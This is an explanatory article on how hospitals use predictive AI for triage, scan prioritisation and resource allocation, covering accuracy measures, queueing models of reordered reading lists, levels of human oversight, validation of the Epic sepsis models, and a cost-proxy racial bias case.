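# AI for Resource Allocation and Diagnostic Prioritisation in Hospitals, with Human Oversight

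## What hospitals use AI to rank and allocate, and who decides

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide which patient staff see first, whose scan a radiologist reads first, and who gets a bed, an operating slot or an hour of a nurse's time. Triage means sorting patients by urgency, diagnostic prioritisation means changing the order in which staff review scans, tests or referrals, and resource allocation means deciding who gets something in short supply. Most of the software for this work is predictive AI, which uses past patients' records to estimate how likely a current patient is to have a cardiac arrest, miss an appointment or be discharged by noon tomorrow, for example. A nurse, doctor or manager usually makes the decision formally, and the software counts as decision support.

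In the 1970s, researchers built MYCIN, a program of hand-written if–then rules that recommended antibiotics for severe infections, but few programs of that type reached everyday use. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (Hadweh, Niset and colleagues, 2025) places the shift to statistical scores for intensive care in the 1990s. Machine learning followed in the 2010s, once developers could use the large stores of patient histories in electronic health records.

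### One patient's path

A hypothetical 74-year-old woman arrives by ambulance with a fever, abdominal pain and some confusion. A triage nurse measures her pulse, blood pressure and breathing rate, asks a few questions and gives her an urgency category. Software can suggest a category from the same measurements and the nurse's typed note. According to RAND Europe's *Using AI to support triage and navigation in the NHS*, which outlines an evaluation of AI in the UK's public health service, AI is already used for triage in certain areas, but little is known about what works and for whom. The evaluation deals mostly with general practice, the stage before hospital care.

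A doctor then orders a CT scan. The images join a reading list, normally ordered by arrival time and the urgency the doctor marked on the request. An image-analysis program can check the scan before a radiologist opens it and, if it detects signs of a dangerous finding, flag the scan or move it up the list. *Emergency radiology*, a roadmap for radiology departments, describes flagging critical findings as a way to help radiologists put urgent cases first. Software can also vet imaging requests before the scan takes place. *Establishing a framework for development, prioritization, and assessment of artificial intelligence technology*, which concerns a large UK teaching hospital, lists this vetting among the possible uses in a radiology department.

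The scan shows an inflamed bowel, and the patient goes to a ward. Nurses there record her vital signs every few hours, and the record system turns them into a warning score. Older scores, such as the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), add up points for each abnormal measurement. Hadweh and colleagues point out that such a sum reflects the patient's current risk but not whether she is improving or getting worse. Newer systems also use trends and combinations of measurements. One of them, eCART, was developed from the records of more than 250,000 hospital stays.

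Overnight her score rises and the ward doctor requests an intensive care bed. One is free, but two other patients could also use it. Software may estimate how sick each of the three will become, or forecast which current patients will leave by morning. The surgeons then decide to operate, and her case has to fit into an operating list that is already full. A program may predict how long each operation will last, or which reserved sessions will have unused time. Aldosari (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, groups such tools under patient flow, discharge planning and capacity prediction.

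### From data to action

The steps are much the same at each of these points. A model takes in data, such as vital signs, blood results, an image or the text of a note, and predicts the patient's risk. The hospital compares that risk with a threshold and flags patients above it. A tool that only orders a list can sort by score without a threshold. A person sees the flag or the new order and decides what to do, and then somebody acts, by drawing blood, starting antibiotics or opening the scan.

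The model usually comes from supervised learning. Developers collect past cases in which the outcome is known, such as admissions with and without sepsis (life-threatening organ failure caused by infection), and fit a formula that separates the two groups as well as it can. In logistic regression, the method behind many of the older intensive care scores, the formula is

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

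where each x is a measurement, each b is the weight that the fitting procedure gives it, and a sets the baseline. The result always lies between 0 and 1. Larger machine-learning models replace the weighted sum with something far more flexible, but their output is still a number of this kind.

People make two choices in the chain that a user at the bedside may never notice. Developers choose what the model should predict, and they often have to settle for a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one the hospital cares about. Someone also chooses the threshold, which determines how many false alarms staff get for each patient they catch. The model affects the patient only through the last link, the action. A model can predict very well and change nothing if the flag appears after the doctor has ordered antibiotics, or if no nurse is free to respond.

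### Finding disease, ranking patients, dividing a resource

On a screen these tasks look alike, because each ends in a number beside a name. They need different evidence all the same.

A tool that detects disease accurately may still rank patients poorly. Whether a scan shows a bleed doesn't depend on the other patients in the hospital, but ranking by urgency does, because moving one patient up the list moves someone else down. The right order depends on how much waiting would harm each patient. A confirmed but slow-growing cancer, for example, can wait longer than a possible stroke.

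Even a perfect prediction does not determine how a hospital should divide a fixed resource. Suppose the software correctly gives one patient a 40% risk of death and another a 90% risk. If the second patient is beyond help, the free intensive care bed may do more good for the first. Whether the bed should go to the patient in greatest danger, the one who would gain most or the one who asked first is a question of values, and a risk score doesn't include an answer unless someone has built one in.

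Hospitals can use the same program for different tasks. Aldosari notes that they may use AI for mammography as a second reader, as a triage tool or to reduce workload. A test of how well the program detects cancer is most relevant to its use as a second reader. It does not measure what happens to the women whose images the program gives the lowest priority in triage.

### What the accuracy figures mean

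Four measures recur in the research, which a hypothetical example can illustrate. Of 1,000 patients admitted to a hospital, 5% have sepsis. An alert has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it flags 80% of the patients with sepsis, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it leaves 90% of the patients without sepsis unflagged.

| Illustrative example | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
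| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The system finds 40 of the 50 septic patients and misses 10. It also raises 95 false alerts, because it wrongly flags 10% of the 950 patients without sepsis. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the condition, is 40 out of 135, or about 30%. If a nurse needs ten minutes to check each alert (again an invented figure), checking the false ones takes nearly 16 hours.

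Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

On a ward where 1% of patients have sepsis, the same alert produces 8 true alerts and 99 false ones per 1,000 patients, so about one alert in thirteen is correct. In a unit where 20% have sepsis, two in three are correct. Nurses on the first ward would have good reason to think the software useless, even though it is identical in both places.

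Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. A higher threshold might lower sensitivity to 60% and raise specificity to 96%, which in the original example means 30 true alerts, 38 false ones and 20 missed patients instead of 10. Accuracy, the share of all patients whom the system classifies correctly, is a poor guide to this trade-off, because a system that never raised an alert would be right for 95% of admissions, compared with 89.5% for the alert in the table.

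The AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, is the probability that a system scores a random true case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the example there are 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.85 would mean that the septic patient has the higher score in about 40,000 of them. Hadweh and colleagues report an AUC of 0.85 for eCART in predicting cardiac arrest and transfer to intensive care, against 0.70 for an older points score. eCART is therefore clearly better at ordering patients by risk, but its AUC does not show how many alerts a ward would receive in a day, which depends on the threshold and on the patients.

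### How much control the person keeps

"A human makes the decision" can describe very different arrangements. A practical way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing.

| The person's role | If the person does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decides with advice | The output changes nothing | A warning score appears beside a name, and a nurse decides whether to call a doctor |
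| Approves a proposal | The proposal waits | Software outlines a tumour for radiotherapy, and an oncologist checks the outline |
| Can veto | The output takes effect | A flagged scan moves up the reading list unless a radiologist moves it back |
| Only monitors | The output takes effect, and so do the next ones | A ventilator adjusts its own settings while staff watch |

The radiotherapy case is already routine in Britain. The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*, a summary of its 2025 workforce census, reports that 81% of UK cancer centres use AI in this way, and that about three quarters of those say it reduces their workload. Self-adjusting ventilators also exist, although Hadweh and colleagues describe most AI applications in ventilation as being in research or limited use. IDx-DR, which Aldosari describes as an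 autonomous system for detecting diabetic eye disease, goes further by returning a result without a specialist first reading the image.

In the strict sense, a human in the loop must review or approve an output before it takes effect, which rules out the last two rows of the table. Human oversight is a broader term for any arrangement that lets a person understand, question, override or stop the system, though a law may define it further. A person's role in practice can also differ from their formal one. An oncologist who is supposed to approve each outline has something closer to a veto if they have only a few seconds to check it. A radiologist working from a reordered reading list sees the scans that were moved up and has little occasion to ask about the others.

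Staff who have the authority to overrule a machine may not use it well. Automation bias is giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves, so that its errors become the person's errors. A doctor may act on a wrong alert, such as by giving antibiotics to one of the 95 patients in the example who do not have sepsis. A doctor may also drop a suspicion of sepsis in one of the 10 missed patients because no alert came. The opposite fault is ignoring correct advice. Staff who have learned that seven alerts in ten are false may start to dismiss them all, including the 40 that are right. Researchers measure automation bias by giving clinicians deliberately wrong advice, but a hospital has to worry about both faults, and a remedy for one can easily worsen the other. For example, urging staff to take alerts more seriously can increase automation bias.

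### How widely hospitals use these tools

The most recent national figures come from the United States. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals, weighted to represent the country. They found that 81% of hospitals used some kind of AI and 69% used predictive AI. Hospitals used AI to predict inpatient risks such as sepsis or falls (70%), to help interpret images (55%), and in scheduling (53%), for which the questionnaire's examples were missed appointments and the use of reserved time blocks. The 70% is slightly higher than the share reporting any predictive AI, which suggests the answers are approximate. Generative AI, which writes text, was used by 77% of hospitals, but mainly to draft notes from recorded consultations, which doesn't involve ranking patients.

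The 2024 figure was 71%, but it isn't directly comparable with the 2025 figure, so the two don't show that adoption has stalled. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) covers only software integrated with the electronic record and leaves out hospitals that answered "don't know". The 2025 count includes software outside the record and treats hospitals that answered "don't know" as non-users. In both surveys, independent hospitals were less likely to use predictive AI than those belonging to a larger system. In 2024, 37% of independent hospitals used it, against 86% of those in a system. In 2025, hospitals in a system were still 24 percentage points more likely to use it after adjustment for size, finances and other characteristics.

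Chang and colleagues also asked who was responsible for checking the models. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 66% named a dedicated committee or task force, 60% named department leaders, and three quarters named more than one party. While 82% had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, only 58% evaluated or monitored all or most of them after deployment. Sharing responsibility may mean that more people check the models, but it may also lead each party to assume that another is doing it.

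The Royal College of Radiologists found that 75% of UK radiology departments used AI in 2025, up from 69% a year earlier. They use it mostly to help read scans, with 58% of departments using it to point out features on scans, 13% for rotas and 12% for managing referrals and appointments. *Establishing a framework for development, prioritization, and assessment of artificial intelligence technology* reports that nearly 80% of the more than 1,200 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration by April 2026 were for radiology. For the rest of Europe, the available figures are mostly by country, so the share of hospitals using AI is unknown. WHO/Europe reports AI-assisted diagnostics in 32 countries of its region, or 64%.

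In two surveys, few respondents reported using AI in emergency departments. In a Czech survey reported in iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny nemocnic využívají umělou inteligenci, Vojtěch chystá novou strategii*, 82.9% of respondents named radiology as a place where they use AI and 1.9% named emergency admissions. *Early Insights Among Emergency Medicine Physicians on Artificial Intelligence* (Shy, Baloescu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 658 American emergency physicians between September 2024 and February 2025. Only 4% reported AI for triage, 4.6% for managing capacity and patients waiting for a ward bed, and 3.2% for staffing. These percentages are rough, since the respondents were volunteers who made up about 2% of their professional college, and use may well have grown since. More relevant to oversight, 58% did not know whether their own health system used AI to run the emergency department.

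## Queueing models: what moving one patient forward does to the others

A radiologist's reading list is a queue, so software that moves one scan up makes other patients wait longer. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can estimate how much longer from a few facts about a department. Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have published several such models. *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) models one program that looks for one disease. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to several programs and several diseases on the same list, because departments had begun to install more than one program.

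### The parts of the model

The arrival rate, λ, is the number of scans that join the list per minute. The reading rate, μ, is the number that one radiologist can finish per minute, so a radiologist who takes 10 minutes per scan on average has a reading rate of 0.1. In the model, scans arrive at random moments and reading times vary widely, with many short reads and a few very long ones. Traffic intensity compares the two rates:

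ρ = λ / (μ × number of radiologists)

At a traffic intensity (ρ) of 0.8, a single radiologist is busy 80% of the time. Patients still have to wait, because scans sometimes arrive in clusters and one long read delays everyone behind it. If the radiologist reads scans in order of arrival, the average wait is the mean reading time multiplied by ρ / (1 − ρ). With reads averaging 10 minutes, patients wait an average of 10 minutes at a traffic intensity of 0.5, 40 minutes at 0.8 and 90 minutes at 0.9.

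The software splits the list into two priority classes, flagged and unflagged. The radiologist reads every flagged scan before any unflagged one, and reads each class in order of arrival. Some versions of the model add a class above both, for scans that a doctor asks the radiologist to read at once. *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2024) found that these urgent requests hardly change the time the software saves, even when they make up half of all scans, probably because they delay the other scans by similar amounts with and without AI.

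The model also needs a rule for when a flagged scan arrives while the radiologist is reading an unflagged one. The radiologist may drop the current scan and return to it later, which queueing theorists call preemptive-resume, or finish it first. The 2023 and 2024 papers assume interruption, which gives the software its largest benefit. Mastrianni and colleagues model both rules.

### One radiologist, with and without flags

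Suppose that one radiologist takes 10 minutes per scan on average, always finishes the current scan, and works at a traffic intensity of 0.8, so that a new scan arrives every 12.5 minutes. One patient in ten has the disease. The software has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 89%, which are the averages that Thompson and colleagues calculated in 2024 from the FDA summaries of 82 tools. It therefore flags

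0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.11 = 0.194

or 19.4% of patients. For two classes, flagged (+) and unflagged (−), the formulas of Mastrianni and colleagues for the average wait are

W₊ = (λ₊V₊ + λ₋V₋) / [2(1 − λ₊S₊)]

W₋ = (λ₊V₊ + λ₋V₋) / [2(1 − λ₊S₊)(1 − λ₊S₊ − λ₋S₋)]

where S is the mean reading time in a class and V is the second moment of the reading time, meaning the average of its square. With the model's spread of reading times, V equals 2S², or 200 here.

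In both formulas, half the numerator is 8 minutes, the average time a new arrival waits for the radiologist to finish the current scan. The term λ₊S₊ is 0.155, the share of the radiologist's time spent on flagged scans, so a flagged patient waits 8 / (1 − 0.155) = 9.5 minutes. For an unflagged patient, we also divide by 0.2, the share of time the radiologist is free, which gives 47.3 minutes. Unflagged patients wait for everyone already ahead of them and for any flagged patient who arrives in the meantime.

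| Group | Patients per 1,000 | Average wait in arrival order (minutes) | Average wait with AI (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, flagged | 95 | 40 | 9.5 |
| Diseased, missed | 5 | 40 | 47.3 |
| Not diseased, flagged | 99 | 40 | 9.5 |
| Not diseased, unflagged | 801 | 40 | 47.3 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 40 | 40 |

Patients with the disease wait 11.4 minutes on average instead of 40, but the five whom the software misses wait about seven minutes longer than they would have without it. More than half of the patients who move up do not have the disease. Reordering the list adds no reading capacity, so the average wait across all patients stays at 40 minutes. The 194 flagged patients save about 5,900 minutes in total, and the other 806 lose the same amount.

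If the radiologist interrupts the current scan instead, flagged patients wait 1.8 minutes and unflagged patients wait 49.2. The saving for diseased patients rises from about 29 minutes to about 36, which agrees with a figure in the 2024 paper. Mastrianni and colleagues also print a shorter pair of formulas that they label non-interrupting, but these give the same 1.8 and 49.2 minutes, so they appear to describe the interrupting case.

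False positives add the most waiting time for patients at the back of the list. If specificity in the example fell to 60%, flagged patients would wait 12.6 minutes instead of 9.5, but unflagged patients, including those the software missed, would wait 63 minutes instead of 47. A hospital that tracked only the waits of flagged patients would barely notice the change. If the software flagged everybody, the list would return to arrival order.

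An average extra wait of seven minutes may also understate the risk to missed patients. In *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020) simulated the chest X-ray list of a university hospital. They warned that when the AI misses a critical finding, the X-ray goes to the end of the list and can wait dangerously long, and they tested a way to counteract this. According to a review, *Evolving and Novel Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Thoracic Imaging*, the average turnaround for critical findings in this study fell from 80 minutes to between 35 and 50. The average wait for sick patients can therefore fall sharply even if a few of them wait much longer. One possible safeguard is a maximum wait, after which any scan moves up the list whatever its score.

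### Busy and quiet departments

The same formulas show how strongly the result depends on traffic intensity. The table keeps everything else in the example fixed.

| Traffic intensity | Everyone, in arrival order (minutes) | Diseased patients with AI (minutes) | Missed patients with AI (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5.8 | 11.1 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 11.4 | 47.3 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 15.8 | 109 |

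In a quiet department, the software saves diseased patients about a minute. At a traffic intensity of 0.9, it saves them well over an hour, but a diseased patient it misses waits 19 minutes longer than without it. Extra radiologists also reduce the benefit. With two radiologists and a traffic intensity of 0.8, patients would wait only about 18 minutes on average without the software, so there is less time to save.

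Some earlier studies of AI triage software found that it clearly shortened the time to a radiologist's report, while others found no effect. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) tested the single-disease model against the records of one US academic hospital. The team, from the FDA and the University of Chicago, analysed 11,252 chest CT scans of patients with suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. For patients who had a clot, the team compared the average time from the end of the scan to the first report before and after the hospital installed the software.

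| | Before (minutes) | After (minutes) | Observed saving, with 95% confidence interval | Saving the model predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 68.9 | 46.7 | 22.2 (5.9 to 38.6) | 29.6 |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 44.8 | 42.0 | 2.8 (−11.1 to 16.7) | 2.1 |

Scans of all types arrived every 2.2 minutes in working hours and every 3.2 minutes at other times. With three radiologists and an average read of about 6.2 minutes, the traffic intensity was roughly 0.95 in working hours and 0.64 at other times. The software was the same around the clock, and the difference in workload is enough to explain why it saved time only in working hours.

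The match is encouraging but not a demanding test, because the observed saving in working hours could plausibly be anything from 6 to 39 minutes, a range that many models would hit. The records did not show how many radiologists were available. Staff estimated three to four, and the predictions in the table assume three. With four, the model predicts almost no saving in working hours. The researchers had to drop 5,327 scans, nearly a third of the original set, because the hand-entered scan time was later than the time of the report. The period with the software ran from about December 2019 to April 2022, which includes the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic, when other things in the hospital also changed.

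### Several tools on one list

The single-disease model divides patients into those with the target disease and everyone else, but on a real list some of the others have different emergencies. Mastrianni and colleagues studied this problem in brain imaging, with three conditions. A large vessel occlusion is a stroke in which a clot blocks a major artery in the brain. A subdural haemorrhage is bleeding beneath the brain's outer covering, and a subarachnoid haemorrhage is bleeding into the fluid-filled space around the brain. Doctors usually look for the blocked artery with CT angiography, which uses contrast dye to show the vessels, and for either bleed with plain CT.

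In the model, 30% of scans were angiograms and 70% were plain CT, and each read took 30 minutes on average. The accuracy figures for the tools came from FDA summaries. In the simplest scenario, with only a stroke tool in use, stroke patients waited less and patients with subdural bleeds waited longer, but the time saved per stroke patient was always greater than the delay per patient with a bleed.

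This balance depended considerably on the stroke tool's threshold. At a traffic intensity of 0.8, stroke patients gained most at the threshold where the tool wrongly flagged about 20% of the angiograms without a blocked artery, and the delay to subdural bleeds was under about 15 minutes. As false positives increased further, stroke patients gained less and the delay to bleeds grew to about 50 minutes.

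Adding a second tool for subdural bleeds helped those patients and took little from the stroke patients. The third scenario added subarachnoid bleeds, for which the department had no tool, and these patients waited considerably longer than they would have with no AI at all. Putting the paper's inputs into the two formulas above, with a traffic intensity of 0.8 and no interruption, gives the following averages:

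| Condition | Tool in use? | Wait in arrival order (minutes) | Wait with two tools (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked artery | Yes | 120 | 38 |
| Subdural bleed | Yes | 120 | 37 |
| Subarachnoid bleed | No | 120 | 140 |

The researchers assumed that subarachnoid bleeds were more urgent than subdural ones. The two tools reversed that order only because there was a detector for subdural bleeds and none for subarachnoid bleeds. A department that judged each tool only by its target patients would count both as successes and never measure the effect on the patients who waited 20 minutes longer.

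False positives from the stroke tool delayed the subarachnoid patients, because the tool checks angiograms and each false alarm put another patient ahead of them. False positives from the subdural tool could help them, because it checks the plain CT scans on which subarachnoid bleeds appear and sometimes flags one by mistake. With a low enough threshold, it moved so many of these patients forward that their wait became shorter instead of longer. Real tools may do this more often than the modelled one, because the accuracy figures came from programs cleared for bleeding inside the skull in general, which may also recognise subarachnoid bleeds.

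A department with several tools must also decide how to rank their flags. It can treat all flagged scans as one class, which the paper calls the priority protocol, or put the flags for the most urgent disease first, which it calls the hierarchical protocol. The hierarchical protocol saves stroke patients a few more minutes but makes patients with subdural bleeds wait longer. It makes practically no difference to subarachnoid patients, who are mostly behind both groups under either protocol. The tools' thresholds also interact. If the stroke tool's threshold is so strict that it flags nobody while the subdural tool keeps flagging scans, stroke patients wait longer than they would with no AI.

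Mastrianni and colleagues could not check these results against hospital data, because they had none that recorded every condition on the list and when each scan entered and left it. They instead checked the formulas against their own simulation, and the two mostly agreed to within 10%. This shows that the mathematics is consistent, but the size of the delays in a real department remains unmeasured.

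### What the models assume away

All these papers compare the software with a list in which all but the urgent requests are in arrival order. Where the urgency marked on each request already sorts the list well, the sickest patients would gain less from software than the example suggests.

The models also assume that AI leaves reading times unchanged. In the worked example, even small changes would matter more to most patients than the order of the list. If the average read took 9 minutes instead of 10, the average wait across all patients would fall from 40 minutes to 23, and if it took 11, the wait would rise to about 81. AI could shorten or lengthen reads. The thoracic imaging review cites an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays in 20.5 seconds with AI and 23.5 without it, but Thompson and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a false flag could slow down radiologists, who may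 search the image for something that is not there.

In the models, radiologists obey every flag. If those in the worked example ignored half of the flags at random, diseased patients would wait about 27 minutes on average instead of 11, and more than half of the benefit would disappear. Radiologists who could tell good flags from bad ones would do better, but they would usually have to open the scan to find out, and by then they would already have given it priority.

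Finally, the models cover only the wait for a scan to be read. Thompson and colleagues did estimate how time saved would affect stroke outcomes, using an earlier analysis in which 3.9% of patients had less disability for every 15 minutes sooner that treatment began. On that basis, saving about 40 minutes would help roughly 11% of patients, but only if each minute saved in reading brings treatment forward by a minute. Thompson and colleagues argued in 2025 that ignoring the later steps may understate the software's benefit. It could equally overstate it, since a patient whose scan is read early may still wait for a specialist, an operating room or a further test. In LungIMPACT, a randomised trial, faster reading did not speed diagnosis.

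## Tests on past records and audits of scores in use

The queueing models take a tool's sensitivity and specificity as given. Those figures usually come from retrospective tests, in which researchers run the software on past patients' records and compare its scores with what happened to those patients. The tests are cheap and put no patient at risk, but a good result at one hospital may not hold at another. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 34 studies, most of them retrospective. The pooled AUC was 0.913, but the review estimated that a comparable model in a new setting could have an AUC anywhere from 0.66 to 0.98. Up to half of the studies reused the same few public collections of patient records, so they provide less evidence than 34 independent studies would.

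### How a retrospective test works

To test a model on past admissions, researchers decide from the records which patients had the condition it is meant to predict. They then give the model only the data that existed before a cut-off, such as the moment the patient first met the definition of sepsis, and check whether the patients with high scores were the ones who had the condition. An internal validation uses records from the hospitals that supplied the training data, while an external validation uses records from other hospitals. Some hospitals also run a model in silent mode, where it scores current patients but staff don't see the scores.

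A score's accuracy can fall at a new hospital because patients there are sicker, the laboratory is slower, or nurses record vital signs less often. It can also fall at the same hospital over the years as patients and treatments change.

A third problem, which researchers call label leakage, can make a model of little use look good. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The orders enter the record, the model reads them, and its score jumps at 12:15. At 3 p.m. the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. In a retrospective test, this counts as nearly three hours' warning, although the score rose only because the doctor already suspected sepsis.

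### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to about 41% of the US inpatient market, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. The model, a form of logistic regression, gave each patient a score from 0 to 100. Epic had developed it on data from three healthcare organisations and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%), and the AUC was 0.63. The table below shows the results at the hospital's alert threshold of 6. The second column is calculated from the published figures by subtraction.

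| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed two-thirds of the septic patients while raising an alert in 18% of all stays. About one alert in eight was correct. Clinicians were already treating most of the 843 septic patients it caught, and only 183 of them had not received antibiotics in good time. Staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment was late.

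Tech Brew (2021) reported that the model was "only correct 63% of the time", a common misreading of an AUC. The 0.63 is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the outcome higher than one without it. According to the table, the model classified about 80% of individual stays correctly.

Part of the gap between Epic's figure and Michigan's arose because the two teams defined sepsis and its onset differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and had set its onset at the time a clinician intervened. Epic's model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh did not think Epic had miscalculated, but he considered Michigan's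 definition more useful for patients.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues then measured how much of the model's performance depended on what clinicians already suspected. Using 77,582 stays at the same hospital, they calculated the results three times, each time discarding more of the later scores.

| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
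|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before staff ordered a test or treatment that suggests sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model did slightly worse than chance. In 85% of septic stays, staff had ordered one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria, so an early warning would usually have to work under the conditions in that row. The row may be a slightly unfair test of the model, because the earlier cut-off leaves less data to predict from and the most common first sign was a lactate measurement, a blood test that doctors don't order only for sepsis. Still, a drop from 0.87 to 0.47 on the same patients is very large for a change in the cut-off alone.

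*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists AUCs for the same software at nine other hospitals, ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. The two lowest came from the hospitals where sepsis was most common, at about 12% of admissions. Pooling these results with the Michigan studies gave an AUC of 0.65, well below Epic's range.

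The same review found that Epic's deterioration index, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care, was almost exactly as accurate as Epic had reported, with a pooled AUC of 0.79. But the AUC of a model that predicts missed appointments fell from 0.77 to 0.62, which matters to a clinic that uses the model to decide which slots to double-book.

### The second version

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, according to a company statement in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The new version, released in 2022, combines many decision trees instead of using one weighted sum, and hospitals can tune it on their own records. Epic trained it on Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires signs of both infection and organ failure. When Patel and colleagues published their review, Epic told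 TechTarget (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*) that most of the reviewed studies concerned first-generation models.

That objection is fair, and the second version of the model is clearly better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it locally. The study set the threshold at each health system so that the model would flag 60% of the septic patients it scored.

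| Health system | AUC | Threshold needed | Positive predictive value | Septic patients left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The first version, running in the background on the same patients, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and positive predictive values of 7% to 14%. The new model also did much better than the first when the researchers discarded scores from after the first sign of clinical suspicion, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90, which suggests that most of the leakage has gone.

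One hospital cannot simply copy another's threshold. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would catch fewer with Emory's threshold of 37. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour when no blood count is available, and the researchers excluded patients who became septic in that hour without a blood count. If we count those patients (last column) as missed, the alert catches about 42% of septic patients at Michigan instead of 60%.

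False alerts are still common. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for every case of sepsis that would begin within the next 12 hours, unless the system silenced repeat alerts.

In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) questioned even the AUC. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, but most studies use only the highest score from each hospital stay. The team compared that method with checking the scores hour by hour against whether sepsis followed within eight hours. They used 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston, where the model was running silently and without local tuning. With the hourly method, the AUC was 0.62 instead of 0.86, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one instead of 6.

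Taking the highest score shows whether the model ever singled out the patient, but a nurse who gets an alert needs to know whether the patient is about to become septic, and the hourly AUC is closer to measuring that. Patients without sepsis went home after a median of 4.7 hours, against 6.8 days for those with it, so they had less time to set off a false alert. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours, a common remedy for alert fatigue, lowered the hourly AUC further, to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm silenced a later correct one. In the four-system study, AUCs were also lower for individual scores, but they stayed between 0.75 and 0.85 over 12 hours. Local tuning may explain part of the difference.

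Sepsis-3 also may not mark the right moment. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3. The new Epic model's typical lead over Sepsis-3 ranged from about 2 to 10 hours across health systems, so an alert can come before the patient meets Sepsis-3 but after clinicians would have started antibiotics.

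As of August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations with 731 hospitals on the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### A score that predicted cost in place of need

A hospital's model can also be accurate but predict the wrong thing. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues showed this in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (*Science*, 2019). They studied a commercial score that a large US academic hospital used to choose patients for a care programme, which gave people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and easier access to appointments. The programme automatically considered patients in the top 3% of scores for a place. For other patients above the 55th percentile, it asked the patient's own doctor to decide.

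The score predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. Cost is a tempting proxy for need, because insurers record it for everybody and care for sick people generally costs more. The software did not use race as an input, and it predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients.

An invented example shows how the harm arose. Two women, one white and one Black, have the same diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease. The white woman's care costs $12,000 a year. The Black woman's care costs $10,200 because she finds it harder to get to appointments and sees fewer specialists. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the Black woman lower, and she will have to become sicker than the white woman to reach the same score. If the cut-off lies between their scores, only the white woman gets the extra nurse.

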